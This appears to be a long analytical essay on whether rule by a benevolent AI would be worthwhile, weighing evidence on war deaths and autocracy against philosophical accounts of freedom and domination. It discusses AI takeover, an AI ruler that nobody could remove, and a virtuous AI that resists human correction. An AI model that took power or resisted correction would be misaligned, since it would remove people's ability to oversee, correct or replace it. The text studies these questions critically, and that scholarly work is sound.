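The number of people killed in conventional wars each year has been rising. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which counts deaths in organised violence worldwide, recorded about 244,600 in 2025, one of the bloodiest years since the Rwandan genocide of 1994 (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026). States took part in 65 conflicts, the most since records began in 1946, and eight of these were between states. Rustad's *Conflict trends* (2026), which also uses UCDP data, gives a total of over 255,000 deaths.

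The share of these deaths that an AI ruler could prevent depends on how far it is prepared to intervene inside countries.

| What the ruler stops | Deaths in 2025 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| The war between Russia and Ukraine, by far the largest between states | 94,700 | 39% |
| All fighting that involves a state, including civil wars | about 153,600 | 63% |
| Also massacres of civilians, and fighting between gangs or militias | about 244,600 | 100% |

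An AI that only stopped states from fighting each other would have had little effect on the war in Sudan, where a paramilitary force massacred civilians after taking the city of El Fasher. To prevent the massacre, it would have had to police the country's interior. Achieving the larger gains in the table would therefore require much more intrusive rule.

UCDP's totals understate the number of deaths caused by war. Our World in Data's *Deaths in armed conflicts by region* explains that they cover combatants and civilians who died because of fighting. They leave out people who die of hunger or disease after a war has destroyed farms and hospitals, and in poor countries those deaths can outnumber the direct ones.

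Even so, organised violence causes only about 0.4% of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year. A ruler that cured a common disease would save more people than one that ended all the wars of 2025. But a typical year is a poor guide to what an enforcer might prevent, because a few huge wars cause most of the deaths. The Second World War killed around 70 million people, which is almost 900,000 a year when spread over the 80 years since it ended. Much of the benefit of an enforced peace would therefore come from preventing wars that might never have happened anyway, so the size of that benefit is as uncertain as the nuclear forecasts.

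### Money spent on armies

Peace would also save money. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets, puts world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, the highest figure it has recorded. This was 2.5% of world output, or $352 per person. The share of output varied widely by country, with Ukraine spending about 40%, Russia 7.5% and Mexico 0.7%.

The world could not save all of this. The ruler would need its own forces and sensors, and countries would still want coastguards and troops to help after floods. If the ruler also needed surveillance as extensive as in Bostrom's scheme, that could cost up to 1% of world output, or two-fifths of the saving. If all the remaining forces instead cost 0.5% of output, people would have about $2.3 trillion more to spend each year, more than ten times what rich countries give in official aid.

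Saving 2% of world output would free a great deal of money, but it would not transform living standards. World output grows by around 3% a year, so the saving is worth less than one year of ordinary growth, and the gain would come only once. A ruler that slowed growth by a tenth of a percentage point would cancel it in about 20 years. Whether AI rule made people richer would therefore depend mostly on how well the ruler managed the economy.

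### Whether strong rulers make countries rich

No AI has governed a country, so the closest evidence comes from human autocrats. Many people believe that a capable ruler whom nobody can obstruct will make a country rich, and they usually cite Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew or China after 1978.

In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and counted 122 changes to democracy and 71 changes back. Simply comparing growth before and after these changes is misleading because dictatorships tend to fall during recessions, so a new democracy tends to start out poor for reasons it did not cause.

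They dealt with this problem in three ways. The first followed each country over time and accounted for how its income was changing before it became democratic. The second compared countries that became democratic with countries that had similar recent incomes and stayed undemocratic. The third used changes in neighbouring countries to predict a country's own change, since democracy spreads in regional waves, as it did in Latin America and Eastern Europe. All three gave similar results. After 25 years, income per person was 20% to 25% higher than it would otherwise have been, or somewhat less than one percentage point of extra growth a year. Daron Acemoglu told MIT News that new democracies are not noticeably richer after five or six years, and that the gain builds slowly after that.

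The evidence on why democracy would raise growth is weaker. Democracies in the study invested more, provided better schooling and health care, and had less unrest. Earlier research had often found that democracy had no effect on growth, or a negative one. Acemoglu and his co-authors attribute this partly to that research's neglect of the recessions. Those earlier results were inconsistent and did not establish that autocracies grow faster on average.

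Averages could hide a few excellent autocrats among many bad ones. Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, looked for them among 1,268 leaders in 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. They compared growth under each autocrat with the world average. Growth was higher by a statistically significant margin under 3.3% of autocrats, which is not reliably different from the 2.5% expected by chance. It was significantly lower under 6.8%, far more than chance would produce.

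They then examined growth in the years around each autocrat's arrival in power. Under the apparently successful autocrats, growth was no faster than before they took office, so most of them had inherited a boom. Growth fell after the harmful ones took over. Because growth varies so much from year to year, even a good leader might not stand out from the noise. The test therefore doesn't rule out good autocrats, but it does show that bad ones are easier to find.

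*Benevolent Autocrats*, by the economist William Easterly (2011), offers an explanation for why so many people think autocracy brings wealth. Of the ten developing countries in his sample where income per person grew by more than 4% a year from 1960 to 2008, nine were autocracies. But the sample included 89 autocracies, so only about 10% of them grew that fast, and another ten failed severely. One of the 13 democracies succeeded and none failed severely, but 13 is too few to show which system produces more successes.

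People also hear much more about the successes. In the same period, the New York Times published an average of about 42,000 articles on each successful autocracy and 5,700 on each failed one. China's size explains some of the difference, but readers would get a distorted impression of the odds whatever the cause. In *Shrinking dictators*, Easterly and Steven Pennings later adapted a method for assessing schoolteachers to assess national leaders. They found that average growth during a leader's time in office is a very poor guide to what the leader contributed, even if leaders do affect growth.

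### Governments that kill their own people

States have killed many millions of people outside battle, and a strong ruler of any kind might do so again. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered nearly 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, more than four times as many as died in combat. He called this killing "democide" and argued that it becomes more likely as a government's power grows. He later raised his estimate to 262 million, mainly by adding the famine under Mao Zedong and more deaths under colonial rule.

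Other scholars think these numbers are much too high. Rummel collected published estimates, many of them from before the Soviet archives opened, and chose a figure between the highest and the lowest. Tomislav Dulić (2004) examined his count for Yugoslavia under Tito and argued that this method inflates the total when some of the estimates are wildly exaggerated. Rummel estimated about 43 million deaths in the Soviet Union under Stalin. The historian Timothy Snyder (2011) estimates that Stalin's government deliberately killed about 6 million civilians, or 9 million if foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps are included.

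Much of the disagreement is about what counts as killing. The famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly, killed perhaps 30 million people. Rummel at first left it out of his total because he thought Mao had not intended it, then included it after deciding that Mao had known about the famine and carried on. But his main comparison doesn't depend on the exact total. Even if he overstated it threefold, governments would still have murdered more people than died in combat.

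This record counts both for and against AI rule. Many of these killings took place during wars, as most of the Holocaust did, and an AI that had prevented the Second World War might have prevented them too. An AI that policed governments could also stop them from killing their own citizens. But an AI that only prevented war between states could make things worse. The Khmer Rouge killed between 1.5 and 2 million Cambodians before Vietnam invaded and overthrew them in 1979, and a strict ban on invasions would have kept them in power.

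The AI might itself become a government of this kind. The Chinese famine killed between 4% and 5% of the country's population. The same share of the world's population today would be more than 350 million people. Organised violence at its 2025 level would take over 1,400 years to kill that many. One failure on that scale would kill more people than preventing ordinary wars could plausibly save, though not necessarily more than preventing a nuclear war would.

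### What carries over to an AI

Some causes of bad government are specific to humans. Mobutu Sese Seko took power in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1965 and ruled for more than three decades. According to Rizio and Skali, he amassed about $5 billion while the average income at least halved. An AI might have no desire for luxury and no relatives to enrich. The economist Mancur Olson argued that a dictator who expects to lose power soon will plunder a country, while one who expects to stay has a reason to let it grow. Human dictators can rarely be sure of staying, because they have no reliable way to arrange the succession. An AI would not need to die, so it could avoid this problem.

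But some of the pressures that make human autocrats greedy also lead a few of them to govern well. In a model by Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu, which Rizio and Skali describe, autocracies do well when a powerful group can dismiss the ruler for poor results. Other autocrats promote growth because they own much of the economy. Nobody could dismiss an AI ruler, and it might not care about owning anything. It would then lack the usual motives for both theft and good management, so its performance would depend almost entirely on its own aims.

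Lack of information might be a smaller problem for an AI than for Mao. During the Great Leap Forward, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state took grain that villages needed to survive. An AI with satellite images could have measured the fields itself. It would find it harder to observe what people want, how hard they are willing to work, or what a farmer knows about a particular piece of land. Market prices reveal some of this, and an AI could keep markets. But anyone whose taxes or freedom depended on its assessment would still have a reason to deceive it.

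The lack of correction is the problem that applies most directly to rule by an AI. In 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward to Mao, who dismissed him and continued with it. The economist Amartya Sen has observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has suffered a major famine, because journalists expose the hunger and voters punish governments that ignore it. An AI without pride might accept bad news and change course sooner than Mao did. But it could correct only the mistakes it recognised. If it misunderstood what was good for people, more accurate harvest figures would not help, and nobody else would have the power to overrule it.

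AI could also make people richer without ruling them. An AI that designed better medicines or ran factories more efficiently could do the same work for an elected government, and people would get most of the benefit without giving up the power to remove it. The economic case for AI rule therefore rests only on the extra gains from overriding people, such as by forcing through a reform that voters would reject. The record of human autocrats gives little reason to expect these gains to be large.

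## What freedom is lost under a kind ruler

Suppose an AI ruler keeps the peace, manages the economy well and rarely gives orders. Whether its subjects would still be free depends on what freedom is, which philosophers have long disagreed about.

### Three kinds of freedom

*Two Concepts of Liberty*, a 1958 lecture (Berlin, 1969), separates two questions that people often confuse, how far a government interferes with its subjects and who governs them. A person has negative freedom to the extent that nobody obstructs what they would otherwise do. Berlin observed that this freedom is compatible with autocracy, since a liberal-minded despot might interfere less than a democracy does. An AI that stopped armies and left everything else alone would take very little negative freedom from most people. It might even give them more, because conscription and wartime curfews also interfere with people.

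The question of who governs concerns what Berlin called positive freedom, which starts from the wish to be one's own master and includes autonomy. The guard would let people make their own private decisions, but it would take at least one decision, whether to fight, away from every nation.

Berlin distrusted positive freedom because rulers can use it as an excuse for coercion. A gambler may wish he had no desire to gamble, and a government that forces him to stop can then claim to have freed him. Berlin accepted that coercion sometimes benefits the person who suffers it, but he called it a "monstrous impersonation" to claim that people have really chosen whatever they would choose if they were wiser. An AI might be able to predict that wiser choice accurately, but people would still not have made it, and an AI that acted on the prediction against their actual wishes would be overriding them.

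Republican freedom, named for the political thought of ancient Rome and its later admirers rather than any modern party, is the absence of domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains it through the example of slaves whose master means well and mostly leaves them alone. On the negative view these slaves are fairly free, and a slave becomes freer as he learns to read his master's moods and stay on his good side. Republicans think this misunderstands slavery, because the master may whip a slave whenever he likes, even if he never does. The entry also describes a colony that wins independence from a neglectful empire and then passes more laws than the empire ever did. Its people have lost negative freedom, but it would be strange to say that independence had made them less free. In 1769 Joseph Priestley made a similar point about Britain's lightly governed American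 colonies, arguing that a power that could make them pay one penny could also make them pay their last.

*Digital Domination* (2025), which applies this idea to AI, notes that republican freedom is more demanding than freedom from interference in one way and less demanding in another. People can lose it to a power that nobody uses, but a law doesn't necessarily take it away if citizens control that law. Whether an arrangement leaves people free can therefore depend on which kind of freedom is meant.

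| Arrangement | Negative freedom | Autonomy | Freedom from domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guard that has never had to act | Almost all kept | Private life kept, but nations cannot choose war | Lost |
| Tegmark's hidden "protector god" | Mostly kept, as far as people can tell | People feel in charge, but the AI holds the actual control | Lost without anyone knowing |
| An AI that directs work and family life | Mostly lost | Mostly lost | Lost |
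| A democracy whose citizens regulate daily life in great detail | Mostly lost | Collective autonomy kept, private autonomy mostly lost | Mostly kept |

Few people would want to live in the strict democracy in the last row, so freedom from domination can't be the only kind of freedom worth having. But anyone who values it at all has a reason to object to even the mildest AI ruler.

### Sparrow's argument

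In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Many researchers who worry about this prospect ask how to make such machines friendly. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people would be unfree even if these researchers succeeded.

He relies on Philip Pettit, the philosopher who has done most to develop the republican view. According to Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other is in a position to make. An AI ruler could clearly interfere in choices that people would otherwise make for themselves, so the argument depends on whether its power is arbitrary. In Pettit's sense, power is arbitrary if its holder can use it or not as it pleases, and nothing forces the holder to respect the interests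 of the people affected, as those people judge them. A ruler could therefore behave kindly and predictably for a thousand years and still have arbitrary power.

Citizens can live under laws and taxes without being dominated because they can contest what the government does. Pettit wants every interest and idea that guides the state to be open to challenge from every part of society. Sparrow says power has to be "hostage to reason", meaning that a government must listen to people and justify itself in terms they accept. If it fails to convince them, something must be able to stop it, and the ultimate check is their ability to overthrow it.

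Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would fail this test even though it would interfere only when that was good for people. His reason is that a dictator who does this is still a dictator, and his subjects can act as they wish only as long as he lets them.

The AI might instead act only as an executive, asking people what they wanted, listening to their debates and carrying out their decisions. Sparrow sees some merit in this, since AI can often help people reach goals they have set themselves. However, most writers on superintelligence assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. Such an AI would listen to reason only by choice, and people could do nothing if it stopped.

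Sparrow finds an AI that never wants to harm anyone harder to deal with, and admits that it pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He argues that people are still subject to such an AI's will if it could harm them should it want to. They would be free only if its design made it incapable of wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose this limit on a superintelligence, and he is unsure whether a machine with permanently fixed desires would count as an agent. Fixing its desires would also be risky, because the AI's idea of people's interests might differ from people's own idea of them, and nobody could correct it.

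Sparrow also uses Pettit's eyeball test. Free citizens, rich or poor, can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, because none of them can interfere with the others at will. Sparrow says that an AI probably won't have eyes and that looking into its cameras would reassure nobody. People would have a strong reason to please it, as dogs and cats please whoever feeds them, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react. He says that many women and employees already know this kind of relationship.

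Sparrow concludes that "the pets of kind owners are still pets", and that if AI research might really produce a superintelligence, people should reconsider it. He does not deny that humanity should agree to become an AI's pet in some circumstances, but he thinks people should then see this as a threat rather than a promise.

### Whether unused power takes freedom away

A common objection to the republican view is that it implies domination is almost everywhere. A strong man could overpower most of his neighbours, and a nurse could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination*, some critics would therefore count only actual or attempted interference. Republicans can answer that what matters is what a person could do without being punished. The nurse would probably go to prison for infecting the wound, so her power over the patient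 is limited. This answer does not excuse an AI ruler, because nobody could punish it.

The encyclopedia also includes a hypothetical case in which Columbus sailed around the Americas without ever landing. Europeans would still have had the power to destroy the societies there, but it would be odd to call this European domination. One difference between this case and a guard that never acts is that people would know about the guard and plan around it. A government that disbanded its army because resistance was hopeless would have changed its policy without receiving an order. Similarly, an employee who has watched the boss fire his colleagues does what he is told, even if the boss has never threatened him. Colossus could remain silent for decades after blowing up two missile sites, and people would still be living under its threat.

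Other critics think that domination is bad only because it makes interference more likely. If so, a reliably benevolent AI would take almost nothing from people, because the chance of harmful interference would be tiny. Pettit replies that people can reduce this chance either by getting a better master or by reducing their master's power over them, and that only the latter makes them freer. This is unlikely to persuade someone who feels that the kind master's slaves are free enough. The intuition that they are not free enough may also be strong partly because of real slavery, in which masters were seldom kind for long and one human being's ownership of another was itself an insult. It is unclear how much of that intuition would remain if the master were a machine that was certain to stay good.

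Republicans disagree among themselves about what makes power arbitrary. Some think power is not arbitrary if publicly known rules reliably control it. An AI guard that enforced a single published rule against war, and could neither change that rule nor go beyond it, might meet this standard even if nobody could remove the guard. Others, including Pettit, think the people affected must control the power themselves. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her the key tonight, but he doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions and she can get the key back tomorrow. People who handed power to an AI ruler could not take it back in this way.

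Pettit's position on inner limits also gives the AI's defenders only partial support. He allows that a limit inside the powerful party can end domination if it disables that party as a deep-seated neurosis would. An AI incapable of wanting to harm people might meet this condition with respect to harm. But it could still override people for what it believed to be their own good, and Pettit treats such paternalism as a clear case of domination. It would stop dominating them altogether only if it were unable to act without their control, and then it would no longer be a ruler.

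Sparrow doubts whether a machine with fixed desires would be an agent, and many republicans hold that only agents can dominate. If both are right, such a machine could not dominate the people it ruled. It seems more sensible to conclude, as the philosopher Gwilym David Blunt does, that a system can dominate people too. Blunt describes a legislator who programs automatons to enforce his will against part of the population and then dies. Nobody can reprogram the automatons, and they are too simple to be agents. If only agents can dominate, nobody dominates the victims, although they are as helpless as before.

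When human institutions dominate people, republicans usually recommend reforms such as replacing officials or narrowing their powers. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that there is nothing to reform when the domination comes from a gap in ability rather than an institution's design. A parliament might keep a legal right to overrule a superintelligence but be unable to use it. Rost considers the objection that a theory built for creatures of roughly equal ability is bound to condemn a superintelligence. He answers that the same tests give mixed results for central banks, courts and emergency powers, so they do not reject every unequal arrangement. This is a fair defence of the tests, but central bankers are not much more intelligent than the people they govern. Rost himself concludes that republicans need to develop their theory further before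 they can say what it would mean to control a far more capable ruler.

Good character in an AI ruler would not restore this lost freedom, and it might make the AI harder to restrain. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) argues that, on a broadly Aristotelian view of ethics, a highly intelligent agent flourishes only if it has a sense of its own dignity and some willingness to choose its own projects. Such an agent would resist arbitrary interference, as free people do. A virtuous AI might therefore object to people having unlimited power to correct it, for the same reason that people object to its power over them.

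### Luck's reply

In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), the philosopher Morgan Luck compares developing a superintelligence to boarding a plane. People accept a small risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they would be foolish to board, whatever the odds of a crash. If Sparrow is right that even a friendly superintelligence would be bad for people, developing one would be a similar mistake.

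On Luck's reading, Sparrow argues that people should want to be free, so they should not want anything to dominate them. A friendly superintelligence would dominate them, so they should not want one to exist. Luck then applies this argument to God, understood as an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good agent who might never intervene in the world. Sparrow's answers seem to apply just as well. God would interfere only for good reasons, but people could not control this interference. God might consult them, but they could not overthrow God. Most philosophers of religion regard God as an agent even though God cannot have immoral desires. Nobody could look God in the eye as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God does not exist, which Luck expects many people to find hard to accept.

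Some people do accept it. The journalist Christopher Hitchens, for instance, compared God's rule to a celestial North Korea. Believers can also reply that God's goodness is more secure than an AI's. On the account that Luck borrows from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, perfect goodness follows from God's knowledge and freedom, so God could not turn out to be bad. An AI's goodness would depend on how people had built it, and they can make mistakes. The comparison with God shows that people may not object to domination by a being whose goodness is guaranteed, but that does not show that they should build a ruler without that guarantee.

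Luck's own view does not depend on religion. He asks readers to imagine a future in which humanity has a friendly superintelligence that cannot act against human interests. Despite its efforts, its technologies make people decadent, and to protect their luxury they decide to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. Humanity destroys or dominates all sentient life. An alternative future is the same, except that the AI can act against human interests and stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though its AI dominates humanity.

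Luck concludes that people should want optimal rather than maximal freedom, meaning as much freedom as possible while still allowing interference for the right reasons. An AI that aimed at this would have to weigh each intervention against the freedom it would take away. He thinks it would be wrong to stop a parent who scolds a child a little too harshly, but right to stop one who burns the child with a cigarette.

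The two futures show that domination can be better than an atrocity. But the AI in the second future is policing humans to protect aliens, so the example doesn't support a ruler that overrides people for their own good. Luck also stipulates that the AI intervenes only when it should. One could just as easily imagine a third future in which the AI mistakes a harmless space programme for an invasion and cripples humanity to prevent it. An AI between these two, able to refuse to design weapons but not to give orders, might have prevented the massacre without ruling anyone.

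### A child who never grows up

Luck supports his view with the example of parents and children. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents dominate their children, and that preventing this entirely would deprive children of more important things, such as adequate care and intimacy. She thinks societies should look for the way of raising children that involves the least domination. Luck uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. He acknowledges that children are vulnerable in ways adults are not, and he does not claim that humans are too immature to govern themselves.

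Much of what makes parental power acceptable would be missing from AI rule. Parents' power ends after about 18 years, and good parents spend much of that time preparing their children to do without them. Courts can also take a child away from parents who abuse their power. A ruler, however, can easily decide that the adults it governs have not yet grown up. In the opening chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that children need protection from their own actions, and he also defended despotism over "barbarians", provided that it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. He spent his career at the East India Company, which ruled much of India.

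The analogy also depends on what growing up means. If it means catching up with the ruler, humans might never do it, because a superintelligence could stay ahead of them forever. But an 18-year-old can leave home once she is able to run her own life, even if she is less wise than her parents, and most adults already meet that standard.

Some people need a guardian all their lives because an illness or disability prevents them from making certain decisions. The analogy can therefore hold even if the ward never grows up, as long as there is something humanity cannot do for itself. A defender of AI rule could argue that humanity has shown it cannot safely keep nuclear weapons. This would be a reason to give an AI guardianship over those weapons, but not to put it in charge of schools or marriages. A human guardian who claimed such wide powers would have to justify them to a court.

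Luck says the main question is whether a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate people, and he is not particularly confident that it would be. If it were, people might have no reason to regret its existence, even if nobody could prove that it was good. But people deciding whether to build or obey such an AI need good evidence of its character beforehand. Their later contentment would come too late to inform that decision, and the AI itself might have caused it. Luck's reply therefore answers the claim that no AI could ever be fit to rule, but it does not show that any particular AI is.

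Sparrow and Luck disagree less than their titles suggest. Luck accepts that a friendly AI would reduce people's freedom, and Sparrow accepts that people should submit to one in some circumstances. They disagree about how much the loss should count. Berlin would say that it is a loss either way. He insisted that "a sacrifice is not an increase in what is being sacrificed", though he was willing to sacrifice freedom for other goods and named peace among the things that could compensate for the loss.

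### Choosing one's own plan of life

Even if a kind ruler produced better results than people would achieve by themselves, they might still lose something by not making their own choices. Mill considered a very similar case in *On Liberty*. He granted that someone might be "guided in some good path" and kept out of harm's way without choosing it, but asked what this person would be worth as a human being. He argued that people who let the world choose their plan of life need only the ability to imitate, while those who choose it themselves have to observe, foresee, decide and keep to their decision. They develop these abilities only by using them. Mill thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the imperfect people of his own time for human-shaped automatons that could build houses, fight battles, try cases and say prayers.

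Mill's argument is partly a prediction that people who make no choices will become less capable. But he also called individuality one of the principal ingredients of human happiness. On that view, a person who never directs her own life is missing something, even if her life is pleasant and her abilities don't suffer.

Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), applied the argument to politics. He pointed out that a good despot would have to be all-seeing and able to supervise every district of a country in a 24-hour day, then supposed that a man of "superhuman mental activity" could manage it, which is roughly the ability expected of an AI ruler. He objected that the people would become passive. Few would think about public questions if their thinking could change nothing, and people with nothing to do for their country would stop caring about it. He believed that in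 an advanced country a good despotism was worse than a bad one because it weakened people's capacity to resist, and that the mild rule of Augustus had prepared the Romans for Tiberius.

A despot might avoid this by allowing a free press and elected councils while keeping supreme power in reserve. Mill thought this arrangement could not last. Public opinion would eventually turn against the ruler, who would have to either give way and become a constitutional monarch or fight the people and lose in the end. This prediction does not apply to an AI that nobody can defeat. It could tolerate protest for centuries without giving way, while its subjects knew that they held their liberties, in Mill's phrase, "on sufferance".

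Berlin doubted that Mill's link between freedom and character was reliable. He noted that independent and truthful people have grown up at least as often in severely disciplined communities, such as the Calvinists of Scotland and New England, as in tolerant ones. The effect on character would also depend on how much the AI controlled. Mill wrote that despotism does not do its worst as long as individuality survives under it, and an AI that only prevented war would leave people plenty of chances to exercise their judgement in work, science, love and local politics.

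The subjects of Tegmark's protector god feel in control, so they would plan and argue as energetically as free people do, and Mill's worry about character hardly applies to them. If they have still lost something, it must be because actually directing one's own life matters in itself, apart from its effects. Berlin made a related point when he wrote that blocking every door but one before a man denies that he has "a life of his own to live", however noble the prospect beyond that door and however kind the people who arranged it.

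People who judge only by outcomes would not count this as a loss. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that the disempowerment of all humans would be much less bad if the AIs that took over went on to create a good future. Rost, by contrast, draws on a tradition in political theory that regards self-government as valuable in itself. On this view, a community may reasonably refuse a more capable ruler even if that ruler would get better results. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people are numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any influence over civilisation's direction. It treats this as a possible existential catastrophe, but acknowledges that whether it counts as one depends partly on which forms of influence matter.

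Most parents would refuse to let an expert raise their child, even if they believed the expert would do it slightly better, and few people would call them irrational. But many would change their minds if the child's life depended on it. This suggests that people value running their own affairs for its own sake, but only up to a point.

### Powers that people already cannot remove

A sceptic may reply that hardly anyone has the freedom that AI rule would supposedly take away. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) observes that any form of government or communal living limits individual freedom. Many people also live under governments they cannot vote out. Citizens of Fiji have no vote on how the United States or Russia uses missiles that could ruin the harvests they depend on. Even in a democracy, one vote almost never decides who governs.

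However, voters acting together regularly remove governments, though no single voter can. Even dictators fall, and their subjects can sometimes escape across a border. Under a worldwide AI ruler, all of humanity acting together could not force a change, and nobody could leave. Many people already live under powers they cannot remove, but that does not make it good to extend this condition to everyone else.

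The sceptic's point is stronger when it concerns domination by other people. Republican theorists worry about private masters as well as the state, and an AI could protect a wife from a violent husband, or a village from the militia that taxes it. Pettit wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the republic he described. An AI ruler might free people from many private masters but become a master they could never remove.

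The loss would be greater for people who have more political control now. A Swiss citizen, who votes several times a year on national laws, would give up much real control. A North Korean has almost none to give up and might gain a lot of negative freedom, though she would also lose the chance that her country will one day govern itself.

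## Telling good rule from rule that only looks good

Sparrow and Luck could stipulate that their AI was friendly, but people living under a real AI ruler would have to judge it by its conduct, and it could seem benevolent without being so. Its goal might be too narrow and overlap with people's good only for a time. Its subjects might have stopped wanting what it denies them, it might control what they know, or it might secretly serve a few humans.

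### A goal that is too narrow

An AI built only to prevent war would do much of what a benevolent ruler would do. It would disarm armies, settle border disputes and perhaps feed hungry regions, because hunger causes unrest. People could watch it for decades and see no difference until peace conflicted with something else they valued. Suppose a religious revival made millions of people happier but slightly raised the chance of a civil war. A benevolent ruler would weigh the happiness against the risk, but an AI built only to prevent war would give the happiness no weight and suppress the revival. It might also restrict travel or the study of physics to reduce the risk of war.

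The computer scientist Stuart Russell has explained why this is likely. A system whose goal depends on only some of the things it controls will often push the others to extremes if that helps even a little. An AI that minimised deaths in war could do this to privacy and family size.

Giving an AI guard a narrow goal doesn't guarantee that its powers will be narrow. A defender might favor such a goal because an AI with no views about religion has no reason to impose any. But almost everything people do slightly affects the chance of war, so the goal of preventing war could justify controlling almost everything. A modest target, such as fewer than 1,000 war deaths a year, would help because the AI could stop adding controls once it had met the target. Even then, it might keep tightening its control to become more certain of meeting it.

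Perfect peace is poor evidence that an AI ruler is benevolent. The ruler would give better evidence by accepting a slightly higher risk of war so that people could travel or worship as they liked.

### Subjects who stop wanting more

In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), the French writer and politician Alexis de Tocqueville imagined a ruler whose subjects would have little to complain about. The people are equal and similar, each absorbed in small pleasures and hardly aware of the rest. An "immense and tutelary power", absolute but mild, provides for their needs, directs their industry and manages their main concerns. It is glad to work for their happiness but insists on being the only judge of it. It seldom forces anyone to act, but it covers society with small, complicated rules that discourage initiative, until the nation resembles a flock of timid, hard-working animals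 with the government as shepherd.

Tocqueville thought that elections could continue under this mild despotism, and that people would console themselves for having guardians with the thought that they had chosen them. Unlike an AI ruler's subjects, his citizens could still vote their guardians out, but he doubted that people who had stopped managing their own affairs would choose well. Democratic governments have since taken on many of the tasks he listed, and their citizens still protest and change governments, so the decline he feared is not inevitable. But he had noticed that it is hard to judge any ruler by its subjects' contentment, because the ruler may have shaped what they want.

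The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster analysed this difficulty in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster asked why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if a lack of options may have produced those wants. If only present wishes count, the fox loses nothing by going without grapes, and a ruler could satisfy everyone by lowering their hopes.

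Elster called the fox's new wish an adaptive preference and distinguished it from two similar changes. A Buddhist who trains herself to want less does so on purpose, while the fox doesn't notice what is happening to him. Someone who prefers the country after living in both the city and the country has learned something about each. Giving people their options back can help separate learning from adaptation. If a woman prefers the country only while she is stuck there, and prefers the city as soon as she can move, her preference depended on her options. Elster therefore proposed that a person's preferences are autonomous only if her ranking of two things doesn't reverse merely because her options change.

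People under an AI ruler could not apply this test to their opinion of the ruler. They could say whether they wanted self-government, but nobody could then give it to them and ask again. Elster also pointed out that necessity cannot have shaped a person's desire for something if the person is free to have it or do without it. So if a mild AI ruler let a woman change her religion, her satisfaction with her religion might be good evidence, but her satisfaction with the ruler, which she could not change, would be much weaker evidence.

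Amartya Sen raised the same problem about poverty. People who have lived with deprivation for a long time may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and report little dissatisfaction. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in India. Sen later noted that people in Kerala lived longer than people in any other Indian state but reported the most illness, while people in Bihar lived much shorter lives and reported far less. Keralans seem to have learned from schools and clinics to notice when they were ill.

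Sen concluded that people should judge a society by what its members can do and be, such as living a long life, reading or taking part in politics. An AI ruler whose subjects were healthy, educated and free to travel would do well on most of these measures. It would do badly on political participation, even if its subjects were happy with that.

Critics object that the idea of adaptive preferences makes it too easy to dismiss what people say about their own lives. The philosopher Uma Narayan (2002) discussed veiled women in a religious community in Old Delhi who found the veil a burden in some ways but valued the standing it gave them. They had made a compromise they understood. Many disabled people say that their lives go well, and outsiders often wrongly assume that they have just lowered their standards. Giving up an impossible ambition can also be sensible. Adaptation is therefore a reason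 to look for evidence besides contentment, not proof that contented people are mistaken.

An AI ruler could also use the idea to dismiss its opponents. Elster observed that some people want things because they cannot have them. The ruler could explain every demand for self-government this way, much as Colossus attributes people's objections to pride.

### Control over what people know

Subjects with fully independent wishes can still misjudge a ruler if they are misinformed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI systems write or select most of the news, analysis and entertainment people see. People could still check some things for themselves, such as whether the shops had food or their neighbours had disappeared, but they would find it much harder to learn whether the ruler had bombed a distant city.

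The main argument for an AI ruler, that it prevents wars, would be the hardest to check because those wars never happened. Whether or not the AI was honest, nobody could prove or disprove its claim to have prevented them. If it ruled the whole world, there would also be no independent country to compare against.

Free media can make people less critical of a government. The political scientists Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller (2009) compared East Germans who could watch West German television with those around Dresden, where the signal was too weak. In surveys from the late 1980s, access to West German television made people more satisfied with the East German regime, probably because the programmes entertained them. An AI ruler could therefore leave the media free and still have high approval for reasons unrelated to how well it governed.

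However, an AI that nobody could remove might have little reason to lie. Human dictators hide their failures partly because they fear being overthrown, whereas Colossus announces its killings to the whole world. An AI's honesty after taking power would therefore be weak evidence that it was kind. False information would do the most damage before a handover, when people could still refuse to give the AI power.

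### The experience machine and reported happiness

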